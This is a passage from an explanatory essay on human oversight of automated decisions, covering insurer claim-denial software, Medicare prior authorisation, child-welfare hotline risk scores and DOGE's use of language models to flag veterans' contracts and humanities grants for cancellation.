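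The first profile, for people the ministry expected to find work with little help, covered 2% of the unemployed. The second covered 65% and gave access to most programmes. The third, for those furthest from finding a job, covered the remaining 33%. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that being put in the third profile in practice reduced people's chances of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in it.

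Counsellors could change a profile but rarely did. HIIG reports that the rules made changes difficult, so the low number of changes is not evidence that counsellors trusted the scores. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government's own evaluation found that 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. His main objection was that the law should have specified which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. Like the Arkansas rulings on home care, the decision concerned how the government had introduced the system. The ruling gave counsellors no right to disagree with a score, so a new tool with a proper basis in law could have left them in the same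 position.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, carried out this review.

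Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure did not match its diagnosis, the software sent the claim to a queue for denial. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

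Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

The savings depended on doctors signing denials this quickly, with almost no review. Having a nurse and then a doctor examine a claim, as was usual, could bring the cost of a denial to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small bills instead. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated that Cigna would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which would not have covered the cost of a proper review.

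Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

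Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings with the right diagnosis codes, and that patients have already been treated when the reviews take place, so nobody is denied care. When asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna said this was incorrect but would not explain further. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

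Muney defended the system on different grounds, saying it was a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. If the list is sound, a doctor who read the file would usually reach the same decision, and a slower review would only raise costs for everyone. Van Terheyden's case shows that the list could be wrong, but not how often. Appeals would reveal little about the error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

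### The case against UnitedHealth

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns a company called naviHealth that helps manage patients' care after they leave hospital. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

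Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement. The "90% error rate" often quoted online comes from their complaint, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with the Australian aged-care appeals, a 90% success rate would not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong.

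InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to depart from the projection. If it applied to the average of many patients, they could extend one person's stay only by shortening someone else's.

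UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that staff use the software to suggest what care a patient should receive and to help families plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The court has not yet decided the case. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. He allowed two contract claims to continue because UnitedHealth's own insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced its medical directors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports.

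*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and of how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The plaintiffs will therefore find it easier to learn what staff did with the estimates than whether the estimates were accurate. The court expressly postponed deciding whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

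The court also cited a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but UnitedHealth changed both the contractor and the software, so the increase alone cannot show which was responsible.

The plaintiffs are seeking more than the cost of care that UnitedHealth refused to cover. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included human review that they did not receive. By this argument, a member could have lost money even if a doctor would have made the same decision. UnitedHealth wants to argue in response that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator. Under the timetable in *Order Amending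 Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The trial could begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

Better evidence about mistaken denials comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on 19 insurers by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In June 2024, these insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals they reconsidered.

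Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, patients appealed 180 and won 171. The appeals alone show only that between about 17% and 99% of all refusals were wrong. The share is 17% if the insurers were right about everyone who did not appeal, and 99% if the other 820 patients would all have won.

Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that insurers reversed refusals only when they were wrong. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, suggests that insurers expecting few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they receive. In that case, the reversals would be weaker evidence of error, but the first reviews would look no more careful.

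NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures concern admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's family complains about the end of his stay, and the inspector general did not attribute the refusals to nH Predict. The figures are still a reason to doubt naviHealth's first decisions, whether people or an algorithm made them.

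### Medicare's rule for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of such approvals in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had grounds for concern about skin substitutes, since average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

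In each state, one private company reviews the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can seek approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and let the company check the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it for that reason. The guide does not require this for approvals. Concentrating the clinicians' time on refusals is sensible, since a mistaken refusal can leave a patient in pain. But the guide lists technical errors in a request as a separate ground for refusal, and does not repeat the requirement for a clinician there.

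After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition, who could then learn what the form left out. But Arizona physicians spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange the conversation and then waited weeks for it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

According to the National Law Review, CMS pays the companies for a refusal only if the doctor does not resubmit the request and win approval within 120 days, so a company could profit from a mistaken refusal if the doctor gave up. CMS tries to counter this by scoring the accuracy and speed of decisions, and it can reduce a company's payment for poor results.

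Early results show that the trial has reduced how much care people receive. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the care people no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

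Some of the reduction may have come from delays and paperwork. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher with back pain, told CBS News that he spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). When his clinic asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form, he didn't go. In Texas, officials estimated that companies approved 62% of requests at the first attempt. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* summarises records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. According to those records, within three months CMS had demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies.

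In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined that CMS should have submitted the trial for congressional review before it started, as Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Senate Republicans later voted down an attempt to end the trial, and CMS plans to add more services. The results so far don't show how often clinicians disagreed with the software when it suggested refusal.

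### State laws on the doctor's own judgement

Some states have tried to specify what an insurer's reviewer must do. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base its result solely on group data. An estimate based only on how long similar patients needed care would not meet that requirement.

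Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, addresses the problem at Cigna more directly. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 unread claims at once would plainly break this rule. A doctor who opened each file for five seconds and agreed with the software would be harder to catch, because the law sets no minimum review time and a regulator cannot observe independent judgement directly.

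These laws also leave many patients unprotected. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions, and it exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance law. A patient in Lokken's position who lived in California might therefore get no help from SB 1120.

### How to read an override rate

Suppose an insurer tells a regulator that its doctors reviewed 1,000 denials proposed by software and overrode ten. This 1% override rate could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that the doctors fail to catch its errors.

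In the excellent system, ten of the 1,000 denials are wrong and an attentive doctor finds all of them. In a bad one, 200 are wrong and a hurried doctor finds one in 20, which is also ten. This leaves patients with 190 wrongful denials, but the insurer reports the same 1%. The rate combines how often the software is wrong with how often the reviewer notices, so neither can be worked out from the rate alone. Because it also includes any correct results that the reviewer changed by mistake, a high rate is no more reassuring. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study overrode the formula in 18% of cases, and most of the judges made the predictions worse.

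A blind re-review can tell the two cases apart. The regulator draws a random sample of the denials and gives the full files to other doctors, who do not know what the software or the first doctor decided. In a sample of 300, they should find about three wrongful denials in the good system and about 60 in the bad one. Doctors disagree about difficult cases, so two of them should judge each file independently. If they disagree on 10% of files, a small difference from the original decisions is weak evidence that those decisions were wrong. If the regulator also wants to know about wasted money, the sample should include approvals.

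Reviewers can be tested directly with planted errors. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays. An insurer could add 100 old claims with the wrong result to the doctors' queue and count how many they correct. The attentive doctor would catch nearly all of them and the hurried one about five. The errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a doctor who spots a hysterectomy billed for a man may still miss an unusual reason for a blood test. The insurer would also have to remove the planted claims before any letter reaches a patient.

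Time records are easier to collect, but they are better for exposing a bad review than for proving a good one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's figure rules out a review of the file even if no errors are known. A longer average is harder to interpret, because a doctor who reads one file in ten for 20 minutes and signs the other nine unread averages two minutes per case. The regulator needs the time for each case and a record of whether the doctor opened the documents.

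Accepting a result usually takes one click, while changing it may mean writing a justification and explaining it to a manager. A reviewer may therefore let a result stand despite knowing it is wrong, as a Polish counsellor might have done. An auditor who plants errors can see that a reviewer failed to correct them, but not why, so the auditor should also ask reviewers in confidence which results they would have changed.

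CMS already scores the WISeR companies on accuracy, so it could include such checks in that score. If its auditors decide a random sample of requests without seeing the company's decisions, the score will measure whether patients got the right result. Auditors who instead start from the company's decision and look for reasons to reject it may defer to it, as the company's clinicians might have deferred to the software.

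## Child-protection workers and the hotline score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score to help child-protection workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some scores too low and others too high, accidentally creating something like a planted-error test. The workers did not know about the fault, but they often made the decision that the correct score would have supported.

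### From the telephone call to the score

When someone such as a teacher or a relative calls the county's hotline, a call worker hears the allegation and can look up the county's records on the family. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse and bodily injury. In other cases, the worker decides whether to send an investigator, and the caller may be vague or know only part of what happened.

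The county's records hold hundreds of items that could be relevant to a case, too many for a worker to weigh consistently in one decision. In August 2016 the county therefore introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes its first version. The tool's developers trained two models on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home, and the other how likely someone is to report the child again. Both use records about everyone connected with the report, including their earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services.

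The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If the older of two children scores 12 for placement and 17 for another report, and the younger scores 9 and 14, the worker sees a 17. If either child's placement score reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", though with a supervisor's approval the worker can still decline to investigate.

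The worker has the caller's account of what has just happened and can judge how the caller came to know of it. The tool uses neither, but it combines the records the same way every time, whereas a worker may overlook an old entry or give too much weight to a shocking one.

### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault lay in the database queries that supplied the tool's data. Some wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a parent with a long history as if they had none, even though the history was still in the county's records. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

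When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate no matter how low the displayed score was. They would have missed many of these cases if they had followed the displayed score.

Workers were less good at recognising false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high.

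The correct score is a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. County staff also decided which cases received services, so this is not an independent measure of danger to the child.

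Workers could do this because they still had the records that the software had failed to read, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. Cigna's doctors also had patients' files, but signed denials without opening them. The hotline tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors are unsure whether reasons would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the records.

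### Black and white families in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) first reported that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap in workers' actual decisions was 9 points. The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis and sent them a new dataset. They reran the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows their revised investigation rates for cases in which workers had a choice.

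| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The estimate for the tool alone assumes that the county would investigate every child the tool rated high-risk. That is 58% of all children, more than workers investigated, and investigating more children can by itself widen the gap. But the gap was 11.7 points for the mandatory label, which covered only 26% of children, so the number of investigations alone can't explain the tool's wider gap.

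The racial gap in workers' own decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived. Workers kept the tool from widening that existing gap, though Cheng and colleagues' title could suggest that they became more even-handed. The figures also do not show what the right gap would be. Equal rates would be fair if Black and white children in these reports were in equal danger, but neither the tool nor the workers' decisions can establish whether they were.

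The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the revised analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also question the comparison, because it measures workers against the outcomes the tool predicts, which are not what workers are trying to decide.

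GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes one worker as saying that someone's imprisonment ten years ago had nothing to do with the present situation. An old conviction may help predict whether a child will enter foster care over the next two years, yet be of little use in deciding whether today's allegation needs a visit.

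### How workers talk about a score

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with Allegheny's workers and observations of how they made decisions. The researchers found that workers relied on the score more or less depending on what else they knew about the family and how capable they thought the tool was. Workers also responded to organisational pressure to use it, and knew that its predictions did not match their own aims.

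People don't always describe their own reasoning accurately, so recordings of real decisions are a useful check. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. A randomly chosen subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

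The teams gave little weight to scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another team, unsure whether to investigate, learned nothing from an 8. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have made a middle score easier to interpret, but the workers discussed only the score.

The workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores. If the score matched their decision, they noted this and moved on. If it did not, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. They said that it relied too much on the past, gave certain risk factors too much weight and left out context, such as a recent divorce that had led a parent to start drinking, or the fact that the child was now spending nights with a different adult from the one in the old allegations. In one case of suspected neglect that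 scored 19, a worker objected that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school, and the team did not investigate.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's cuts, which nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. In the other, the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling it to a new allegation of sexual abuse.

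Much of what these workers said about context was sensible, and the tool did lack the facts they mentioned. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that agreed with them, which suggests they were defending decisions already made. Some also misunderstood the tool. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool, unlike Allegheny's, did not use those records. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it can't show whether the teams were right to keep their decisions.

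### A randomised trial in Colorado

A larger Colorado county tested whether children were better off when workers could see a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned whole households, so a family reported again stayed in the same group. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five that had to agree on each decision.

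The score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It summarised past records, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, and left out the current allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the child-protection agency did not control. During the follow-up period, children in the group with the score had about 13 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children, 21% fewer than the roughly 17 per 100 in the group without it. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

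An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 15 in 1,000 to 6, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance either. The trial was too small to show whether the score reduced visits in which doctors explicitly recorded maltreatment.

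Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. The two groups of children were at similar risk at random assignment. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with the score later suffered less harm, which suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the cases these teams chose to investigate, compared with 6% in the other group.

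In the notes from the discussions, teams with access to the score mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words that distinguished the present from the past, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, including those in which the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers could not rule out that the number itself mattered less than the reminder to think about the family's past.

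A high score did not make teams in Douglas County or the larger county more likely to investigate a family. Yet the trial suggests that the larger county's tool changed which children received help. Douglas County teams reached an initial decision before looking at the score, which they used mainly to challenge that decision, while teams in the larger county saw the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. Neither study tested whether this difference in order affected the results.

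Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had selected the same share of children (30%) for investigation. They already knew the outcomes where the workers and the score agreed. For children whom only the workers would have investigated, they assumed that leaving them out would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped. Under realistic assumptions, workers using the score still did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference could have been due to chance.

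Scores can also help by leading agencies to intervene more in high-risk cases. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for children with the highest scores, little change for the others, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on who sees the child, and different people see a child in foster care.

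### Bias in the records and in the workers

A family that uses public services leaves more records for a scoring tool to use. Suppose two mothers have the same drinking problem. One pays for private treatment, while the other goes to a county clinic and receives benefits. Allegheny's tool may have several entries about the second mother and none about the first. If her score leads to an investigation, the investigation adds another entry, which can raise her score the next time somebody reports her.

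*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) argues that scores built on easily counted facts give an incomplete and biased picture of families, and that the child-welfare system itself puts parents at risk by watching them too closely. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the concern that tools such as Allegheny's embed the effects of this surveillance. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) raises the objection specifically for Black families, because the tools use data from a system already shaped by structural inequality. Excluding race from the inputs, as in the tool Grimon and Mills trialled, would not meet the objection, because the remaining records can still reflect which families were scrutinized.

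Removal from home is also an official decision. If an agency has removed children from some families too readily, a model trained on those decisions will predict more removals of the same kind. Grimon and Mills partly answer this objection with the hospital records, which show that children with higher scores later suffered more harm. This held across the main racial, gender and income groups, so the score was measuring more than official attention. The score could still overstate the danger to one group compared with another.

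Workers have biases too. In the trial's group without the score, Black children with below-median scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similarly low scores. When teams could see the score, the rate for these Black children fell close to that of the other children. In Allegheny, by contrast, the tool alone would have produced a wider gap, and workers prevented it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

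The trial's other findings on inequality should also be read with caution. The gaps in hospital harm between disadvantaged children and others were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but the researchers traced this to an error in their use of statistical software. They also estimate that relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose to investigate without it. The evidence therefore gives some support to using workers' judgement and the score as checks on each other, but it does not show that either is unbiased.

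*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* finds that senior hotline workers are far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation, even when the score and other features of the case are similar. A family's chance of being investigated may therefore depend on who takes the call, an inconsistency that defenders of rules want to remove.

### The tools since then

Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, but other places have kept using theirs. Allegheny corrected its faulty queries and still uses its tool, and in a later version investigation is the default recommendation for reports with the highest scores. The county in Grimon and Mills's trial gave workers the score for every new report after the trial ended. Douglas County has updated its tool and moved its meetings online since Eiermann and colleagues studied its early use, so its teams may now use the score differently.

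*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by around 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. This counts against the fear that the tools generally lead to harsher treatment of minority families, though a fall in confirmed findings does not itself show that children were safer.

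### When workers' judgement helps

Bail judges also had facts that the formula lacked, but most of those in the mid-Atlantic study did worse when they overrode it. The kind of fact probably matters. A missing telephone number is weak evidence of what a defendant will do, whereas a caller's report that a father is driving drunk with his daughter in the car describes the danger itself. The county in Grimon and Mills's trial deliberately gave its tool limited information and trained workers not to decide on the score alone. The workers knew that their job was to judge the current allegation.

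Team discussion may have helped, because colleagues can correct a worker who gives the wrong reason for dismissing a score. The evidence for this is thin. Every team in the trial had several members, so Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with people working alone. Larger teams reduced some inequalities more than smaller ones did, but did not clearly prevent more harm. Allegheny's workers corrected many wrong scores without such team meetings.

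There is better evidence for letting workers disagree with the score. Allegheny's workers, with a supervisor's approval, turned away many wrongly labelled cases. Colorado's teams needed no permission to depart from the score, and the trial suggests that forcing them to follow it would have added little. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the highest scores seem to have found many of the endangered children that a compulsory rule would have caught.

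De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived, who have never judged cases without a score, would catch its errors as well as workers hired earlier. A county could help new staff build this skill by having them decide some cases before they see the score.

Workers may not always have information about the allegation that the tool lacks. Eiermann and colleagues ask what will happen when newer AI tools can analyse the written description of a caller's report. Workers would then have less information beyond what the tool uses, and would need some other basis for noticing its errors.

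## Language models that read the whole case

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. It can process a caller's account, a doctor's letter or a caseworker's notes without anyone first converting them into points or preset answers. The hotline score, the Arkansas formula and the Australian funding algorithm all worked from fixed fields, and much of the criticism of them depends on the assumption that machines can only work this way.

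Reading free text might have prevented some of their mistakes. A model given the Arkansas amputee's medical history could have inferred why the assessor recorded no foot problems, although nobody had written a rule about amputees. It might also handle the unforeseen cases that worried Alkhatib and Bernstein better, because a prompt can state the purpose of a rule as well as its criteria.

These benefits depend on what text an agency gives the model and what it asks. In 2025, American officials used language models to identify government contracts and grants to cancel, and each time they supplied only a fragment of the file.

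### Veterans' contracts

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, had about 76,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. ProPublica obtained the code for his contract review tool and reported that he finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write it. The VA's press secretary said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done such a review before, so the tool did not replace an existing review.

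The program sent an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the supplier and the price in a first pass, then decided in a second whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Other OpenAI models could already take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA was already paying for.

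Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints his prompt from ProPublica's analysis. The prompt ranked services by their distance from the patient. Direct care, such as a bedside nurse, was exempt, as were "necessary consultants" whose work the VA's own staff could not take over. Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were munchable, as was anything employees could easily do themselves.

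The prompt did not explain what made a consultant necessary or describe the VA's staff. The model still flagged more than 500 contracts for work that the prompt listed as easy to bring in-house. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials hoped to cut its workforce by about 80,000. Lavingia had in effect created a new fixed category, written in sentences instead of as boxes on a form.

Some results were absurd. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several layers removed from patients. It recorded every detail of another contract as "not found", then labelled the contract "munchable" on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Lavingia's prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, so the model might well have left this contract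 unflagged if it had received the relevant text.

Giving the model a longer extract would not have fixed all of its errors. The prompt exempted audits and compliance reviews, but the model flagged many of them as "soft services", a category the same prompt marked for cancellation. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000, although public databases held the correct figures. ProPublica found that every prompt revision meant to correct past errors made the model flag more contracts, and that none protected the kinds of contract it had wrongly flagged.

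The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the munchable ones at the top, and said that no contract ended without human review. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. According to Lavingia, VA staff also corrected the mistaken values, so they checked at least part of the output.

How well they checked the rest is unclear. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. For DOGE lists that predated the tool, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. ProPublica later reported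 that two senators had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

### Humanities grants

Court records give much more detail about a similar exercise at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives and museums. Scholars on review panels used to assess each application before NEH staff and a national council made recommendations. The chair made the final decision and accepted the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes what DOGE did with grants that had already passed through this process.

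Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff therefore rated grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to those subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no background in the humanities or grant-making, then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable".

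Fox first searched for terms such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". For the later review, he pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes and for a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish writings. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, because it said this promoted inclusivity in digitisation. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, reports that ChatGPT also flagged the replacement of a museum's heating and air-conditioning system.

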